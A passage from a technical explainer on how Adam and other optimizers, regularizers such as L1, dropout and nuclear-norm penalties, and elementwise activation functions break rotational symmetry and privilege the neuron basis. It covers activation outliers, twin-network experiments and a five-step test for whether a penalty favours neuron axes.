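step = Qᵀ · Adam(Qg)

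For a fixed Q, this rule still has preferred axes, but Q is random, so those axes have no particular relation to the neurons. Different weight matrices also use different rotations. The method resembles Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations, but it leaves the network itself unchanged.

Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. With the ordinary softmax, a head must distribute all of its weight even when no position is relevant, and the weight often goes to the first token. Their version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator, so a head can give little weight to every position. Using OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

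This figure reflects the combined effect of changing both the softmax and the optimizer. According to the preprint *From Attention to Activation* (2024), each change significantly reduced outliers by itself, with no significant change in perplexity, and the combination reduced them most. Softmax-1 alone stopped heads from concentrating on the first token, but outliers persisted in other positions until the optimizer was changed too.

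The practical motivation was quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to make models cheaper to run. One very large value stretches the range the bits must cover and leaves little precision for the other values. With both changes, storing the weights in 4 bits increased perplexity by 0.3 instead of 3,565.

He and colleagues tested SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in coordinates computed from the gradients' own statistics. They also varied ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. A larger ε makes the denominators more equal and so weakens the separate rescaling of each weight. They trained models with 125 million parameters and three kinds of transformer block. The average kurtosis across layers was:

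| Block | AdamW | AdamW, larger ε | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

These values are not comparable with the earlier ones, because He et al. first compute each neuron's root mean square activation over many inputs, then take the kurtosis of the results across neurons. The minimum is 1, which occurs when all neurons have the same root mean square activation.

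In the standard block, SOAP reduced kurtosis by a factor of 12 and lowered perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. In the gated block, which an earlier group designed to reduce outliers, SOAP did no better than a larger ε. The effect of changing Adam's coordinates therefore ranges from moderate to large, depending on the architecture.

### What the architecture contributes

Only the architecture varies in the first column of the table, and kurtosis differs by a factor of five. The Outlier Protected block of He and colleagues has no standard normalization layers. It scales down what each block adds to the stream and normalizes queries and keys to keep attention stable. In models with 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW, kurtosis exceeded 600 with standard blocks but peaked below 10 with Outlier Protected blocks, at a similar loss. Extreme outliers depend on both the optimizer and the architecture.

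He et al. connect outliers to how similar a layer's representations of different inputs are. The separate gains in normalization layers are not the main reason for outliers, since a model whose normalization had no trainable parameters had the highest kurtosis of the variants they compared.

Let X have one row per input and one column per neuron, with n rows, d columns and a mean squared entry of 1. The entries of XXᵀ are inner products between inputs, and those of XᵀX are inner products between neurons. The squared entries of these two matrices have the same sum. If K is He and colleagues' kurtosis, then

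n²d · K + Σ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ²

where the sum on the left runs over pairs of different neurons and the one on the right over all pairs of inputs. The right side grows when representations of different inputs become more similar. K does not have to grow with it, because correlations between neurons can take up the increase.

Rotating the layer leaves the right side unchanged but can change the relative sizes of the terms on the left. Suppose every input has the same representation in a layer of 768 neurons. K is then 768 if that representation lies along one axis, 1 if it is spread evenly across the neurons, and about 3 in a typical random orientation. If the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, K is 1 after every rotation. Similar representations therefore make a large K possible, but only if something aligns their common direction with a coordinate axis.

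In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues found that the layer with the most extreme outliers, where K exceeded 1,000, also had the most similar representations, with an average correlation above 0.8. They also report that this relationship depends on whether the optimizer rescales each coordinate separately, as one would expect from the equation.

Outliers can persist even with an equivariant optimizer. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) reports that replacing Adam with Muon was not enough to eliminate them in models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Its full method also changes the architecture. Muon's step for a weight matrix has no preferred axes, but a transformer can still have a separate gain for each coordinate, and practitioners commonly train the embeddings and the output layer with Adam. Either could reintroduce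 preferred axes into the residual stream.

### What Adam gains from its coordinates

Adam's training speed can depend on the coordinates in which it computes its steps. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed AdamW's steps in randomly rotated coordinates and measured the slowdown. Rotating all parameters together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and a small vision transformer by 96%, but barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. SGD trained equally well with and without the rotation, which confirms that the procedure itself did not impair training.

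These rotations are much broader than rotations of one hidden layer because they mix weights from different layers. Maes and colleagues also tried narrower rotations. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did not slow training, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Mixing only the weights that leave the same neuron slowed training, though less than mixing a whole layer did.

Rotating a hidden layer mixes weights in two ways. In the matrix that reads the layer, it mixes weights that lead into the same output, which was harmless. In the matrix that writes to the layer, it mixes weights that leave the same input. The harm from this second kind of mixing need not come from the residual stream, since it also affects matrices that write to feed-forward neurons, where the nonlinearity makes single neurons matter. Elhage and colleagues trained models with built-in rotations of only the residual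 stream and found no loss in performance.

Results for the token embeddings support the same interpretation. When Maes and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, the most harmful rotation was the one that mixed embedding weights belonging to different tokens. Rotating only within each token's vector, which mixes coordinates of the stream, had no noticeable effect. Separate step sizes therefore seem useful for tokens but not for stream coordinates. Maes and colleagues conjecture that token frequency explains the difference. Adam can take larger steps for rare tokens, whose gradients are usually small, but not if a rotation mixes them with common ones.

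Maes and colleagues also found that GPT-2 trained faster when they rotated Adam's coordinates to align with the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, which they recomputed every few hundred steps. The standard basis is therefore better for Adam than a random one, but not the best.

The basis can also change what a network learns. As described earlier, *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* found that a small rotation of the data left Adam with a worse linear classifier than gradient descent's. The paper also trains a small ReLU network to classify points in the plane, where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. In the original coordinates, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, but after a rotation of 5.6 degrees it learned a straight line. Because the experiment rotates inputs, in a problem constructed to make the effect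 visible, it gives little evidence of how strongly Adam affects the basis of a transformer's hidden layers.

### Nine optimizers on one problem

Singh studied rotations of the hidden layer itself, starting with a problem that has a known answer. The task is to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its entries. The model stores its estimate as a product UVᵀ of two 40-by-40 matrices that start near zero. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements exactly, so the one that training reaches depends on the optimizer. Singh measured recovery error as the estimate's distance from the true matrix, divided by the true matrix's size.

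| Optimizer | Equivariant under rotations | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 |

The two groups do not overlap, even in individual runs, but the pattern has exceptions in other settings. Signum, which uses only the signs of the smoothed gradient, recovers larger matrices almost exactly when trained twice as long. Shampoo, with one of its constants held fixed, does worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes. Singh also constructed an equivariant optimizer with an error of 0.61. Equivariance determines whether rotating the starting point changes the solution, but it does not ensure that the solution is good.

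To separate symmetry from adaptivity, Singh changed how Adam computes its denominators. Adam keeps one for every entry of U and V. A row-pooled version shares one across each row, which makes the update equivariant but still allows different rows to have different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, between Adam's 0.570 in this comparison and scalar-Adam's 0.201. Singh concludes that broken symmetry accounts for about 30% of the gap:

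(0.570 − 0.461) / (0.570 − 0.201) ≈ 0.30

This estimate is rough because it comes from three random seeds, and the row-pooled errors had a standard deviation of 0.106, about as large as the improvement. It also measures the effect of changing Adam's rule, not of choosing a better orientation. In a separate experiment, Singh rotated Adam's starting point on 12 versions of the problem. The solutions moved by a third of their size, but the average recovery error hardly changed, as expected with Gaussian initial weights.

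In the same experiment, reordering coordinates and flipping signs moved the initial weights as far as a random rotation did, but Adam's final matrix stayed the same up to rounding error, as the theory predicts for signed permutations. Gradient descent and scalar-Adam gave the same final matrix after either a signed permutation or a random rotation.

### Training twins

Transformers have no known correct weights, so Singh compares the pairs of networks described earlier, in which one network starts with rotated query and key weights. Both train on the same data in the same order, so an equivariant optimizer should keep their outputs identical.

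Rounding error also separates twins, so the protocol includes three control pairs. The first has no rotation and should remain identical, which checks the code. In the second, one copy differs by a random perturbation of size 10⁻⁷, which shows how quickly tiny differences grow. The third starts from independent random weights. The optimizer breaks the symmetry if rotated twins separate more than the perturbed pair does.

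Singh ran the test on a two-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 47. After one Adam step, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by 0.36%, about 10,000 times as much as those of the perturbed twins. At the end of training, the query–key products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% on average. A rotation does not change this product, so the twins had learned different attention scores, not just the same scores in different coordinates, though their accuracy was almost the same.

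With scalar-Adam, as with SGD, the rotated twins stayed within rounding error of each other. With Muon, they eventually moved far apart, but so did the perturbed twins used as a control, so the cause was numerical instability rather than a broken symmetry.

Singh also repeated the test with LoRA adapters, whose update BA allows the same rotations. Both twins started with BA = 0. Under Adam, their updates differed from the first step and ended 97% apart on modular addition and 28% apart on text. Independently initialized adapters ended about 140% and 130% apart. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the twins' updates agreed to about 14 decimal places.

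The separation has limited practical consequences. Singh trained full transformers on text as rotated twins, rotated one to match the other as closely as possible, and then averaged their weights. This raised the loss by 0.052, compared with 1.72 for networks with independent starting weights. When the twins shared 100 steps of training before the rotation that separated them, the increase was about 17 times smaller than for twins separated from the start. Merging separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 did not raise the loss.

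Adam's dependence on the basis also persisted at small learning rates. Singh trained factored matrices to fill in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record light in many wavelength bands. At the smallest learning rate in the main comparison, the distance from gradient descent's solution was about 300 to 1,700 times as large for Adam as for scalar-Adam. The method that best predicted the missing entries varied between images.

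### Large coordinates and aligned features

Singh's experiments show that Adam depends on the basis, but they cannot show that it aligns features with neurons, because they measure the network's outputs, the product W_QᵀW_K and the recovery error, which are the same in every basis. Twin networks could learn different functions even if neither is axis-aligned.

The kurtosis experiments do measure coordinates, but a single unusual coordinate can dominate the result. Suppose 999 of a stream's 1,000 coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1. If the remaining coordinate is around 10, the kurtosis is about 11, and if it is around 100, the kurtosis is about 830. In both cases, the other 999 coordinates have no preferred orientation, and their features could point in any direction.

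Real outliers resemble this example in that the same coordinates are large for every input, as Kaul and colleagues found. A coordinate with nearly the same value everywhere carries little information about the input, so they suggest that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer rather than meaningful features. This remains a hypothesis, because a coordinate can be large on average and still vary in an informative way.

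Some evidence, such as the comparison of 12 language models by de Varda and colleagues described earlier, suggests slight alignment beyond the outliers. They did not vary the optimizer, so their result does not show that Adam caused this alignment. Showing that would require identifying features in models trained with Adam and with SGD, then comparing how close the features' directions are to the coordinate axes. The optimizer comparisons above measure the sizes of activations instead.

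### Where weight decay fits in

Adam depends on the basis with or without weight decay. Singh's matrix and transformer experiments used no explicit regularization. Maes and colleagues used decoupled decay with a coefficient of 0.1 for both transformers and 0.0001 for the ResNet. They applied it outside the rotated step, with the same coefficient for every rotation, so the decay cannot explain the slowdowns.

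It is less clear how decay affects outliers. Elhage and colleagues do not give a decay setting. Kaul and colleagues and He and colleagues vary the optimizer, the architecture or other settings, but not the decay coefficient by itself. He and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduces outliers, but in PyTorch's AdamW a lower learning rate also reduces the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step, so such a comparison changes both.

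The form of weight decay may affect how large outlier coordinates become. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with Adam, the weights that write to these coordinates are unusually large, and their gradients have unusually small second moments. An L2 penalty inside Adam would therefore shrink these weights faster than others, while AdamW would not apply this extra shrinkage.

The earlier calculation with fixed denominators gives the same prediction. If the denominators for an outlier coordinate are a third of the usual size, so is AdamW's effective penalty on its weights. Outliers should then be larger under AdamW than under Adam with an L2 penalty of similar overall strength. The denominators change during real training, so testing the prediction requires an experiment that varies only the form and strength of the decay.

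## Does every regularizer privilege a basis? How to check

Only some regularizers privilege the neuron basis. We can test a penalty by rotating the hidden layer and checking whether the penalty changes. A penalty that changes may still be lowest far from the neuron axes, as often happens with dropout.

### Fewer solutions in every orientation

Not every regularizer favours the neurons. Without regularization, a linear hidden layer has infinitely many equivalent solutions, and a regularizer can exclude most of them without singling out the neuron directions.

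A regularizer doesn't have to privilege a basis, because it can exclude most solutions without excluding any orientation. Requiring an arrow to have length 1 rules out almost all arrows but no directions. Likewise, an equal L2 penalty removes the freedom to stretch a hidden layer but not the freedom to rotate it. The penalty can also reduce the layer's rank, which confines the representation to fewer dimensions, but those dimensions can still point anywhere relative to the neurons.

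Ordinary training can make weight decay appear to privilege a basis, mainly because of ReLU and Adam. If we add weight decay to a ReLU network, many neurons may become inactive. The decay causes this, but the ReLU had already fixed the basis. In a linear layer, the same decay lowers the rank but generally leaves every neuron active.

Adam can produce outlier coordinates with or without weight decay. Increasing the decay in AdamW shrinks the weights, so each step changes their direction more. If the outliers then change, the decay may have acted only by altering the effect of Adam's steps.

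### The opposite overstatement

Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a few biological constraints, such as limited energy and non-negative firing rates, explain much of how single neurons respond. When discussing energy costs, they write that "all but L2 regularisation break rotational symmetry".

This is right for many of the costs they have in mind. Suppose the total cost sums the same function of each connection's weight. By the same reasoning as Maxwell's argument about Gaussians, all rotations preserve the total only if that function is proportional to the squared weight, plus a constant. The statement also holds for any norm of the activations on a single input. A rotation can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length, so a rotation-invariant norm can depend only on length, which is the L2 norm.

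For weight matrices, more penalties are invariant to rotation. Rotating the hidden layer preserves the singular values of W₁, so any penalty that depends only on them is invariant. The nuclear norm (their sum) and the spectral norm (the largest one) are therefore counterexamples to the claim that every regularizer privileges a basis. *New Perspectives on k-Support and Cluster Norms* (2014) cites a 1937 theorem by von Neumann that a matrix norm is unchanged by rotations on both sides if and only if it is a vector norm applied to the singular values, where the vector norm ignores the order and signs of the entries.

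Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, define one family of this kind, the Schatten p-norms:

(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values. Setting p = 1 gives the nuclear norm, p = 2 gives the square root of the sum of squared weights, and letting p grow without limit gives the spectral norm. An exponent of 1 therefore breaks the rotational symmetry when we apply it to the entries of a matrix, but not when we apply it to the singular values.

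An L2 penalty with unequal coefficients breaks the rotational symmetry, so the claim fails in the other direction too. Talukder and colleagues compare such a penalty with an L1 activation penalty whose coefficients also increase from neuron to neuron. In the L1 version, the norm alone breaks the rotational symmetry, and the coefficients also remove the freedom to reorder neurons. In their tests on synthetic data and images of clothing, neither penalty consistently aligned neurons with the principal directions, although both break the symmetry.

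### Eight penalties and procedures

For the table, we use the earlier network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = (1, 1), and rotate its hidden layer by 22.5 degrees. In the first six rows, we apply the penalty to W₁ alone. The last two give the expected increase in squared error when we add noise of variance 1 to each neuron, or drop each neuron half the time. The inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1.

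| Penalty or procedure | Before rotation | After rotation | Privileges the neurons? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, equal coefficients | 5 | 5 | No | Rotation preserves the sum of squares |
| Nuclear norm | 3 | 3 | No | Rotation preserves singular values |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 2 | No | Rotation preserves singular values |
| L1 on entries | 3 | 3.92 | Yes | Only signed permutations always preserve it |
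| Group penalty by neuron | 3 | 3.09 | Yes | Rotation mixes the neurons' weight vectors |
| Group penalty by input | 3 | 3 | No | Rotation preserves the length of each input's weight vector |
| Isotropic noise | 2 | 2 | No | Rotated noise has the same distribution |
| Dropout | 5 | 3.5 | Yes | It switches off single neurons |

A group penalty sums the unsquared lengths of groups of weights. The groups are the rows of W₁ in the per-neuron penalty and the columns of W₁ in the per-input penalty.

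Lau and Su use the same distinction to design optimizers. A token embedding matrix has one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. They require its update to be equivariant under reorderings of the tokens and rotations of the stream. Dividing each token's update by its length satisfies both requirements, and it gives each token its own step size without setting a separate one for each stream coordinate. Such updates for the embeddings and output layer gave a lower validation loss than AdamW in language models with roughly one billion parameters.

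Isotropic noise can also reduce rank without choosing axes. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) analyses a two-matrix linear network with noise in its weights. Let X have one data point per row, and let the network have m outputs. Up to a constant factor, the noise adds the penalty

m‖W₁Xᵀ‖² + ‖X‖²‖W₂‖²

Both terms stay the same when we rotate the hidden layer. Minimising this penalty over all W₁ and W₂ with a given product gives a multiple of the nuclear norm of W₂W₁Xᵀ, which favours low rank.

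### Dropout privileges the axes but can avoid them

Dropout sets each neuron's activation to zero with probability p during training and divides the remaining activations by 1 − p, so the average output stays the same. For a linear layer with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and a squared-error loss, the random switching increases the expected loss by

(p/(1 − p)) · Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, point out that a rotation can change this penalty even though it leaves the ordinary loss unchanged.

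Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden neurons, with the same weights, w₁ and w₂, on both sides of the hidden layer. To copy its input exactly, the network needs w₁² + w₂² = 1. At a dropout rate of 50%, the dropout penalty is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. This is 1 if one neuron carries the whole signal and 0.5 if both carry it equally, so the penalty is lowest when the weight vector points halfway between the axes.

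Mianjy and colleagues prove more generally that ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for all neurons at every global minimum. With k neurons, the lowest penalty for a given product W is p/(1 − p) times ‖W‖_*²/k, so dropout penalizes the nuclear norm, as L2 weight decay does. But the L2 penalty is the same for all rotations, while the dropout penalty is lowest for those that make ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ equal across neurons. A regularizer's effect on rank therefore doesn't determine its effect on the basis.

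Balancing the neurons also leaves much of the rotation undetermined in a wide layer. With equal weights on both sides, balancing k neurons imposes k − 1 equations on k(k − 1)/2 free angles, so ten neurons give nine equations for 45 angles. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deep linear networks but leaves nonlinear activation functions as an open question.

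An experiment with the toy model of superposition introduced by Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggests that a nonlinearity can change the result. This model compresses many features into a few hidden neurons and reconstructs them with the transposed weights, a bias and a ReLU. The ReLU acts only on the outputs, so rotating the hidden layer does not change the model's output. The model was trained many times with two hidden neurons and equally important features, each active 20% of the time. The direction of the feature with the largest weights was used to measure the hidden layer's orientation in each run.

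Without dropout, these directions spread evenly around the circle. Low dropout rates made them avoid the coordinate axes, as in the linear analysis, but at rates above about 50% they aligned with the axes. The directions in larger hidden layers also aligned with the axes at high rates. With dense features, the effect was much weaker or absent.

The reason for the switch is unclear. Spreading a feature over two neurons preserves part of it when one of them is dropped, but can also cause interference. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular, but not after dropout removes either neuron. Features on separate axes avoid this problem. The even spread without dropout shows that the rest of the training procedure did not cause visible alignment. However, this evidence comes from a toy model, and the common dropout rate of 10% is far below the range in which alignment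 appeared.

### Activation functions as a control

An activation function can align representations with a basis even without a regularizer. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) showed this with autoencoders trained on images of digits and everyday objects. Bird applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along the axes of a rotated basis instead of to each neuron. The representations aligned with the rotated axes, though they should have aligned with the neurons if something other than the activation function made neurons special.

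To exclude other likely causes of alignment, Bird used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights, and no regularization or normalization. The networks reconstructed images rather than classifying them, because class labels would have tied each class to a single output coordinate.

To measure alignment, he swept a cone through the planes spanned by pairs of basis directions and counted the activation vectors inside it. In his main example, a layer of 24 neurons, the count peaked near the rotated tanh axes after training but not before. In a ten-neuron network, he found no comparable pattern when he swept the cone through planes of the neuron basis or a random basis. The smaller networks had no activation function before the layer he measured, so the alignment could not simply result from tanh squashing the activations.

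When Bird replaced the perpendicular axes in a layer of n neurons with n + 1 evenly spaced directions, activations in the smaller networks clustered away from those directions. An activation function, like dropout, can therefore privilege directions without attracting representations to them.

In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), he compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no preferred axes:

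f(h) = tanh(‖h‖) · h/‖h‖

Both functions turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0), but they differ away from the axes. Ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), while the isotropic version gives (0.63, 0.63). With ordinary tanh, representations tended to form narrow clusters organized around the axes, but with the isotropic version they mostly remained continuous. A similar comparison with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative activations instead of removing them, supported the same conclusion.

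These experiments provide the control needed to test a claim about a regularizer. If features align in a network with an elementwise activation function, that function may be the cause. It can't be the cause when adding a regularizer produces alignment in a linear or isotropic network trained with gradient descent, because those networks have no elementwise activation function.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that later layers cannot undo arbitrary rotations of trained nonlinear representations. Even wide networks did not converge to the same basis when they started from different random weights, though their bases became more similar when they shared a few identical frozen early layers. Finding different bases across training runs is therefore not evidence that the rotational symmetry is intact.

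### A check in five steps

1. Write down the transformation and confirm that it preserves the network's outputs. For two matrices, it replaces W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, and a bias b in the hidden layer becomes Rb. If the outputs change by more than rounding error, the architecture already privileges a basis. The regularizer could still strengthen alignment, but the basis would not depend on it.

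2. Evaluate the penalty before and after the transformation. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) uses this condition for rotations of a network's input encoding, and requires the two values to be equal for all weights. Random weights and several rotations make a good numerical test, because special cases can hide a difference. For example, the dropout penalty for the network in the table is 5 at both 0 and 45 degrees, although it is 3.5 at 22.5 degrees. A difference proves that the penalty breaks the symmetry. Minimizing the penalty over R then shows whether it favours the neuron axes or other directions.

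3. Compare one update from θ with one from R·θ, using the same batch and rotating any momentum in the same way. Do this with and without the regularizer. If U(R·θ) differs from R·U(θ) even without it, something else, such as Adam, already breaks the symmetry. If they differ only with the regularizer, the regularizer is responsible. If they agree for all weights and optimizer states, the induction argument of Li and colleagues extends the agreement to the whole run. With isotropic noise, one has to rotate the noise too, which gives an equally likely sample. Rotating a dropout pattern generally gives something that dropout could never produce.

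4. Train from rotated starts, using Singh's twin protocol and its control pairs. If the twins stay together without the regularizer and separate with it, the regularizer breaks the symmetry strongly enough to affect training. If they separate in both cases, the test cannot isolate its effect. Separation alone does not show that features align with neurons.

5. Apply the penalty in a randomly rotated basis and see whether alignment follows it. For an L1 penalty on weights, choose a fixed random rotation Q and replace ‖W₁‖₁ + ‖W₂‖₁ with ‖QW₁‖₁ + ‖W₂Qᵀ‖₁. For dropout, rotate the activations by Q, drop coordinates, and rotate back. Leave the network and optimizer unchanged.

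The last step requires a measure of alignment that works for the neuron axes, the axes of Q and unrelated random axes. It also helps to compare trained networks with untrained ones, as De Varda and colleagues show. They matched single coordinates between language models trained from different random seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original coordinates correlated better than randomly rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training the difference was 0.014, so most of this slight preference developed during training. They excluded the first token of each sentence because its unusually large activations inflated the results.

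The possible outcomes of the last step are:

| Features align with | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The axes of Q | The penalty determines the basis |
| The neurons | Another part of the architecture or training determines it |
| Both, partially | The penalty competes with another influence |
| Neither | The penalty is too weak, favours other directions, or has no suitable structure in the data to act on |

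An equal L2 penalty and its gradient are the same for every Q, so the training run is the same too, apart from rounding error. Alignment therefore cannot depend on Q. If features align with neurons in that run, something other than the penalty must privilege the neuron basis.
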